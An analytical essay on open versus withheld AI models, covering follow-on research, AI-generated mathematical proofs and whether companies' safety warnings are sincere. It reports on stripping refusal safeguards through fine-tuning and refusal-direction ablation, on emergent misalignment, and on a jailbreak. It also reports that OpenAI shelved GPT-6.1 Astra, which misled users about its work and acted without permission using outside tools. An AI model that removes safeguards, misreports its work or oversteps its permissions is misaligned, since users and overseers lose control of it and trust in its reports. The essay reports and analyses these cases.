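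Open weights let a university or ministry avoid the most expensive step, training a model. It can download one, run a small version on ordinary servers and adapt it to a local language without sending its data abroad. Hosted services are a partial alternative, and they are quickly getting cheaper. For example, the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes replies that a cheap service still leaves a foreign company in control of the terms and the data.

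The benefit to poor universities is a good argument for having open models, but a weaker one against withholding the most capable models. These universities usually cannot run a giant model even when the weights are free. They gain most from small models, which few people want to withhold.

Two estimates of economic value have a similar limitation, because neither subtracts harm from misuse. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, calculated that rewriting the most widely used open-source programs once would cost about $4 billion. If every company that uses them had to write its own, the cost would be about $8.8 trillion. The difference shows how much people gain by sharing something that costs almost nothing to copy. For AI models, Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching from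 closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good on benchmarks. Most had not switched, perhaps because they cared about things that benchmarks don't measure.

Open models also give customers an alternative, which limits what a closed developer can charge and whom it can shut out. They do less to reduce the concentration of computing hardware, because a few companies and countries still own most of the processors even when anyone may copy the weights.

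### Does restriction push people out of sight?

Gomes argues that restricting open models can reduce safety because people who lose access turn to unofficial tools, foreign cloud services or developers outside Western rules, where nobody can easily see what they are doing.

The evidence that people turn to something worse when a developer keeps its weights private is mostly indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both cases show that people evade restrictions on AI, but the smugglers were evading hardware controls, and the employees were breaking workplace rules, often perhaps to use an ordinary hosted chatbot. Neither case shows how many people would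 respond to private weights by turning to something worse.

His argument about safeguards is stronger. A common reason for withholding weights is that anyone who has them can retrain the model to stop refusing. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this is also possible without the weights. They undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's retraining service, using as few as ten examples and spending less than 20 cents. Withholding weights therefore does not fully protect a model's safeguards if the company sells retraining. Still, the company can screen the examples that customers submit, which it cannot do once they have their own copy of the model.

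Gomes concedes that the features of open weights that help poorer countries also let people remove safeguards. He wants processors to have built-in controls that record or limit what people run on them, overseen by an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He acknowledges problems with older chips and civil liberties. Such a system might make open release safer, but it does not exist yet, so it cannot justify releasing a dangerous model now.

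### What outsiders can learn about safety

A researcher who has a model's weights can watch the numbers inside the model as it works, change them and see the effect. Another researcher can repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model. Hosted services rarely allow this, and companies retire old models.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and found one pattern that largely controlled whether it refused. Removing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This safety research was also dual-use, because it showed developers how fragile their refusal training was and showed everyone else how to defeat it with little compute.

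Outside researchers can sometimes discover a problem in a model without access to its weights. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, which the team retrained through OpenAI's hosted service, and in an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other researchers soon reproduced it in open models with as few as 500 million parameters and looked inside them for the cause, which required access to the weights.

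Developers that keep their own weights private also benefit from this research. In May 2025, Anthropic released tools for tracing how a model arrives at an answer, and outsiders could use them on other companies' open models. However, a small open model may not behave like the powerful one a company is withholding. Only people with special access can check whether it does, and the company usually decides who gets that access.

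### Publishing the result and keeping the model

A developer can also publish what a model found without releasing the model. Mathematics is a favourable test of this compromise because a proof's correctness does not depend on who wrote it.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems but did not say which. Mathematicians complained that they had nothing to check, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. Many came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

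Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The episode is therefore uncertain evidence that outsiders catch errors faster. But OpenAI keeps earlier versions public, so readers can see what it changed.

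By 29 November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a formal check.

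Checking takes far more human effort than producing the papers did. OpenAI says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this imbalance across science, with testing becoming the bottleneck once ideas take almost no effort to produce. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. That would have kept most of the benefit of openness and spared readers some of the sorting.

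Even a complete formal check leaves gaps, because Lean cannot detect when a proof uses other people's ideas without proper credit. In August, OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs for all of them, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports. Experts who read the work then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, according to Scientific American.

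The proofs also reveal little about the model. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, but not the prompts. Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Without them, readers see what the model can do at its best but learn little about its limits. Anyone judging whether the model is too dangerous to release needs to know both.

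The most famous case came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic mathematician, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. He did not name the version in his announcement, though Mills later reported that it was unreleased. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no human-readable proof. A machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

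Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people must confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that nobody has added an extra assumption. The next day, two organisations that work on Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they ran several independent checking programs on a copy with no executable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. A bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in all of them.

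This is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, and nobody needed access to Claude to obtain it. Formal acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it awards its $1 million prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

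Understanding the proof may take longer still. Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Other mathematicians can now rely on the result but cannot easily learn a method from it. The gene and mouse studies suggest that much of the value of openness comes from people using an idea in new ways, which is hard to do with a proof they cannot follow.

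OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* claims that a May result from an unreleased model had already led to further developments. But the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted about the October release, warned that research on private models could create a two-tier system in which the companies advance faster than everyone else. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express.

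Publishing a model's results while withholding the model works best when the model is dangerous and its results are harmless and easy to check. Results in biology are often hard to check, because a proposed drug needs years of trials. In computer security, the result itself may be harmful if it is a working exploit.

### Average benefits and a hazardous few

Most of this evidence measures the average benefit of openness, but the dispute is about a few findings that might do great harm. Chemistry benefits enormously from open journals, for example, but that does not justify publishing instructions for making a nerve agent.

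A rough calculation shows how much research selective withholding might prevent. Suppose a field produces 1,000 findings, ten of them dangerous, and reviewers hold back eight of the ten. They also hold back 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50. If each of those 50 loses a quarter of its follow-on research, the middle of Williams's range, the field loses about as much follow-on research as 12 ordinary findings would have produced. Many people would accept that loss to stop eight dangerous findings. If the reviewers hold back 30% of the harmless findings, the loss rises to the equivalent of about 74. Both figures may be too low, because complete secrecy would reduce follow-on research more than Celera's mild restrictions did. The economic evidence is strongest against broad or careless rules.

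Critics reply that nobody can reliably pick out the dangerous findings in advance. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) offers some support from robotics. Ukrainian drone makers have used Betaflight, an open program for flying small drones, to build weapons that crash into their targets, and the Islamic State has misused other open drone software. Righetti and Boulanin think misuse is especially hard to foresee for abstract or fundamental research, which may have many later applications.

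Righetti and Boulanin do not think misuse is always hard to foresee. Software for navigating by camera, for example, could clearly guide an armed drone. The critics' argument that misuse is hard to predict is therefore convincing for early research, but much less so for a tested tool with an obvious harmful use. Righetti and Boulanin would keep most robotics work open and limit the riskiest material, for example by removing details or giving access only to trusted users.

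In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, but that publishing code and scientific advances could make the race to build advanced AI closer. For example, a developer with a 12-month lead could spend six months on safety tests and stay ahead. If open publication cut that lead to four months, the same tests would let a rival overtake it, and the developer may decide to skip them.

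On this argument, a finding can be hazardous even if no criminal could use it. A cheaper way to train models would pass any review for biological or cyber misuse, yet it might reduce the leader's advantage more than a paper that failed the review would. Much AI research would then count as hazardous, and withholding it would sacrifice many of the benefits that economists have measured. Bostrom made an exception for openness about safety methods and developers' goals, which he thought was probably good in both the short and long term.

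His argument depends on the leader using its time for safety. Anthropic says it has slowed down for security at least once, but a company could just as well use a longer lead to build the next model. If openness helps smaller developers catch up, as critics claim when they argue for competition, it also leaves the leader less time to be careful.

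## Whether safety is the real reason for withholding

A company that withholds a model or method on safety grounds can also profit from doing so, and critics make three charges on this basis. The first is that talk of danger is advertising, because it brings publicity to a product that few people can test. The second is that safety is a cover for trade secrecy, which protects the company's lead over rivals. The third is that warnings encourage regulation that suits the largest companies, because a company may gain a say in the rules if lawmakers believe its warnings.

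### Danger as advertising

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos in the Core Memory podcast interview *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Zachary Lipton had suspected OpenAI of something similar over GPT-2. The suspicion is that companies stress a product's danger because it makes the product sound powerful. *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (Olson, 2026) calls this a paradoxical marketing strategy that has "worked brilliantly".

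Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) gives an example from a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's training, failures and risks. System cards look like the side-effect warnings on medicines, but companies publish them voluntarily. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold a story from GPT-4's system card, in which the model got a human worker to solve an online test meant to keep bots out. The card left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model, so GPT-4 looked more independent than it was. The omission is a real fault, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was trying to sell the model, since a careless summary would have had the same effect.

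Altman is poorly placed to make this charge. OpenAI restricted its own security model that same month, and Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, whose author discloses a tie to Anthropic, collects his earlier warnings. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote this before OpenAI was founded at the end of that year, so he had no model to advertise. This suggests that at least some of the fear is sincere, though sincere fear can still help sell products.

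Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) offers another innocent explanation. Developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and with early data on later models for months, so they are often warning about something nobody else can see. That may be why their warnings sound like hype, but it also means outsiders have to take them on trust.

Companies mix warnings with sales talk. On a call about the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that safety had to become the company's top priority. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, he also said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the era of human-level AI had begun. Both statements present the model to customers as very capable.

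### Safety and trade secrets

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as reasons for leaving out technical details. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge in an interview quoted by downes.ca that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change. Calling safety a "cover" for the competitive motive is slightly unfair, since OpenAI stated that motive in the report.

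The omissions fit his ranking. The report boasts that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It even gives the form of the equation used to predict the model's final error,

*L*(*C*) = *aCᵇ* + *c*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training. But it leaves out the fitted values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and its graphs set GPT-4's own computing power to 1. A reader can see that the prediction worked without learning how much computing GPT-4 took. A rival planning its own model would have wanted that number badly. Someone who wanted to write phishing emails could not have used it, because he could never have afforded to train such a model.

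One safety argument for such secrecy is Bostrom's point that when rivals catch up, the leader has less time for testing. But this argument would justify nearly any trade secret a leading company has, so outsiders can't use it to tell a safety motive from a commercial one.

Google DeepMind seems to have withheld work for commercial reasons. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a 2025 Financial Times report that the laboratory had adopted tougher review and a six-month embargo to stop competitors benefiting. According to the report, staff found it harder to publish work that revealed valuable techniques or exposed weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation,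 warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had warned of this in 2020. But DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which is harder to explain by rivalry. It may have wanted to avoid a quarrel or avoid publicising a weakness that people could exploit.

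The DeepMind case shows that competition alone can produce the long delays and stricter review that other companies attribute to safety. DeepMind doesn't claim in any of these accounts that the embargo was for safety, so the case isn't an example of a false excuse.

### Rules that favour incumbents

Small (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision,’* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture after the Mythos announcement. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control, but Small explains the term as using safety warnings for marketing. These are separate accusations, because a company could want to impress customers without wanting any new law.

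Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, accuses executives of frightening lawmakers into passing rules that the companies get to write and that make life harder for smaller and foreign rivals. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making, argues almost the opposite in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He thinks the warnings keep regulation away. Where tobacco companies used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research, he argues, AI companies talk about the end of civilisation so that discrimination and deepfakes seem minor. An article published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also argues that the story of dangerous AI keeps regulators away.

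Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Government documents he cites from 2016 and 2021 do not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them then observed it. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules in America, and some months later she pushed to weaken the Act. The sequence is suggestive, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would have changed what politicians worried about regardless of what executives said. Academics with no model to sell signed the moratorium letter too, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that the companies agreed on a plan.

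The two versions of the charge predict different things. If companies wanted to avoid regulation, they would be unlikely to ask for strict laws, yet in June 2026 both leading developers did something close to that. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that Dario Amodei called for binding rules and said transparency alone was no longer enough, while OpenAI proposed an international body with the power to slow development. This counts against the view that warnings are simply a way to avoid laws. It is consistent with Bode's version, but confirming that version would require showing that the proposed rules burden small companies more than large ones.

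That same month, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Trump administration ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including some of its own staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A company seeking favourable rules would not have wanted such an order. Sherwood News reported that officials had cited verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's restrictions. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to talks with the head of Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors.

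The order does not prove that Anthropic never had a plan, because plans can backfire. Its reply to the government is more revealing. Anthropic had stressed the danger of its model when it was deciding who could have it. When someone else was deciding, it played down the jailbreak as narrow and said the same technique might work on other companies' models, which may well have been right.

### What a motive can show

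A company's motive does not settle whether a model is dangerous. A locksmith who warns about burglars wants to sell locks, and there may still be burglars. What the motive changes is how much the warning is worth as evidence. In the usual formula,

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × *P*(warning | danger) / *P*(warning | no danger).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous. A disinterested tester would issue warnings for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. A warning from this tester is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the reader's estimate to about 69%. A company that profits from alarm might issue warnings for 90% of dangerous models but also for 60% of harmless ones. Its warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so it raises the estimate only to about 27%. If the company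 would issue the warning whatever it found, the estimate stays at 20%.

A company's self-serving warning does not lower the probability that its model is dangerous below the initial 20%, and some critics get this wrong. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the company warned more often about harmless models than about dangerous ones, and an ordinary wish for publicity gives it no reason to do that.

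The company's motive matters much less when there is outside evidence. If a disinterested tester confirms the company's warning, and the two judgements are independent, the estimate rises from 27% to about 77%. The tester's judgement alone would have put it at 69%. So motive matters most where the developer is the only source, as Anthropic largely was for the thousands of unpublished flaws it attributed to Mythos in April.

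### Four tests of sincerity

Nobody can observe a company's intentions, but some of its behaviour would differ depending on whether safety or profit came first.

One test is whether the company lets others check its claims. Anthropic did poorly on this in April 2026, when Heidy Khlaaf objected that it gave no rate of false alarms. It did better by letting partners publish unflattering results and by submitting the model to AISI. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give further technical details of GPT-4 to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness. But OpenAI named no parties and set no date, so readers could not tell whether it kept the promise.

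AISI's tests of Mythos and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in are especially useful evidence because neither body sells a model. Both have some incentive to find dangers, since they study them, and both depend on developers for access. But AISI also reported that open models trailed the best closed ones by only months, a finding that critics of withholding can use, so it has not simply repeated the developers' case. The claim of danger therefore no longer depends on the companies' word for hacking, though it still largely does for biology.

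It is harder to establish whether withholding costs the company money. The Next Web points out that warnings are easy to issue, while a company's launches and share sales show its real commitments. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview and subsidised its partners' use of it. During the same weeks it closed a $65 billion funding round at a reported valuation of $965 billion, and on 1 June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Nobody has shown that the fame of Mythos helped with either. But because it could have, the lost sales alone are not a good measure of what the restriction cost, and Anthropic may even have gained money from it.

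A company can also delay a release because it lacks computing power. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Astra to a limited number of businesses. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI εναντίον Anthropic*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that the company said it needed more computing power before a wider release. A company that cannot yet serve everyone loses little by starting with a few vetted customers.

A company's sacrifice is evidence of a safety motive only if a company that cared only about profit would have refused to make it. DeepMind may be another example of a company making a sacrifice for commercial reasons. According to Zeki Data figures reported by Nolan, DeepMind made 49% of research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East in 2022–23, but only 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to scientists.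 The rules were probably a minor cause, since departing staff also had lucrative offers elsewhere and a quarter of them went to Anthropic, which also keeps many secrets. But if the rules did drive people away, DeepMind lost researchers because of a commercial policy.

A better test of whether safety is the real reason is whether a company also withholds findings it could not sell. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals kept its list of toxic molecules private although it had no product to protect. Anthropic withheld the details of unrepaired security flaws, although the details had little commercial value to it and publishing them would have answered many of its critics. This counts only modestly in its favour, because security researchers expect everyone to withhold such details. OpenAI's silence about GPT-4's training is weaker evidence of a safety motive, because those were the details its rivals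 most wanted.

The last test is whether a company says in advance what would make a release acceptable, and then sticks to it. Anthropic kept to its own condition when it released Fable 5 with safeguards. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's critical threshold for hacking, but that new safeguards would "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Both companies did what they had announced, but each wrote its own condition and decided whether its model met it. A condition without a number is easy to satisfy, and a company can change even a written condition, as Anthropic did when it reworded its CB-2 threshold for biological weapons.

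### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, it cancelled the launch in late September because the model had not met its safety standards. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that OpenAI's researchers found in internal tests that the new version wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was more persistent on complex jobs. They also found that it sometimes misled users about what it had done and occasionally continued without permission, even using outside tools when that could be risky. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and continuing to work when a task gets hard.

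The charge that companies withhold models as advertising doesn't fit OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra well. The decision looks expensive, because OpenAI lost a new product just before its developer conference and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. The stated reason, that the model misreported its own work, was also unflattering. Warning that a model is brilliant at hacking partly praises it, but few businesses want an agent that misreports what it has done.

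A sceptic can still explain the cancellation by commercial self-interest. An unreliable agent would have annoyed customers and could have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. The company was already in trouble. Digital Trends notes that a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, and that the company's agents had probed Australian government and United Nations websites. The cancellation may also have cost OpenAI less than it seemed. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and OpenAI hopes to build later models from the same base, so it does not have to write off the most basic stage of training.

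Scientists who commented for the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared it to a carmaker holding back a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. He meant this as support, but it also fits the sceptic's view, because a carmaker has good financial reasons not to sell such a car. Baronchelli added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached its decision.

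The sceptical explanation could be right even if OpenAI was sincere. Its safety staff and its sales staff could have wanted the same thing for different reasons, so the episode reveals little about which reason the company would put first if they conflicted. A harder test would be a model that did what users asked and that customers were eager to buy, but that would help some of them break into hospitals. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model itself behaved, so the case is only indirect evidence of how the company treats misuse by people.

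### The critics' own interests

Many people who question developers' motives also have something to gain. Altman was talking about a direct competitor. Sacks spoke for an administration that, by June, Anthropic was suing over a Pentagon blacklist. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules marked the end of an era of openness, runs Iris.ai, a start-up that builds AI tools for scientific research. Her company would benefit from reading DeepMind's papers.

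Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long disagreed with Amodei about how dangerous AI is, and Fortune (2025) described their quarrel in the summer of 2025 as a war of words. Nvidia sells processors to nearly everyone who trains or runs AI models, so it would lose business if fear of AI led governments to restrict them. Anandkumar and Huyen, who doubted the value of withholding GPT-2, also worked at Nvidia. Yann LeCun dismissed the existential threat while at Meta, which was then giving away the weights of its own models. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so Clem Delangue's praise of them deserves the same caution as Anthropic's alarm about GLM-5.3.

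These interests make the critics' claims weaker evidence without making them false. The same tests apply to their claims. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc all sell tools for finding software flaws, and would like customers to believe that a good tool matters more than access to Mythos. AISLE published its transcripts and a test that weakened its own case, which makes the rest of its results easier to believe. Vidoc did not report its false alarms, an omission of the kind Khlaaf criticised Anthropic for. Delangue offered no measurements to support his claim about fending off millions of attacks.

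AlgorithmWatch has no model or security tool to sell, but it has its own interest in the debate because it reports on harms that automated systems already cause, and those harms get less attention when politicians worry about extinction. Anyone can check that the official documents Kayser-Bril cites leave out extinction. But even if every date in his article were right, his claim about what executives intended when they changed the subject would still be a guess.
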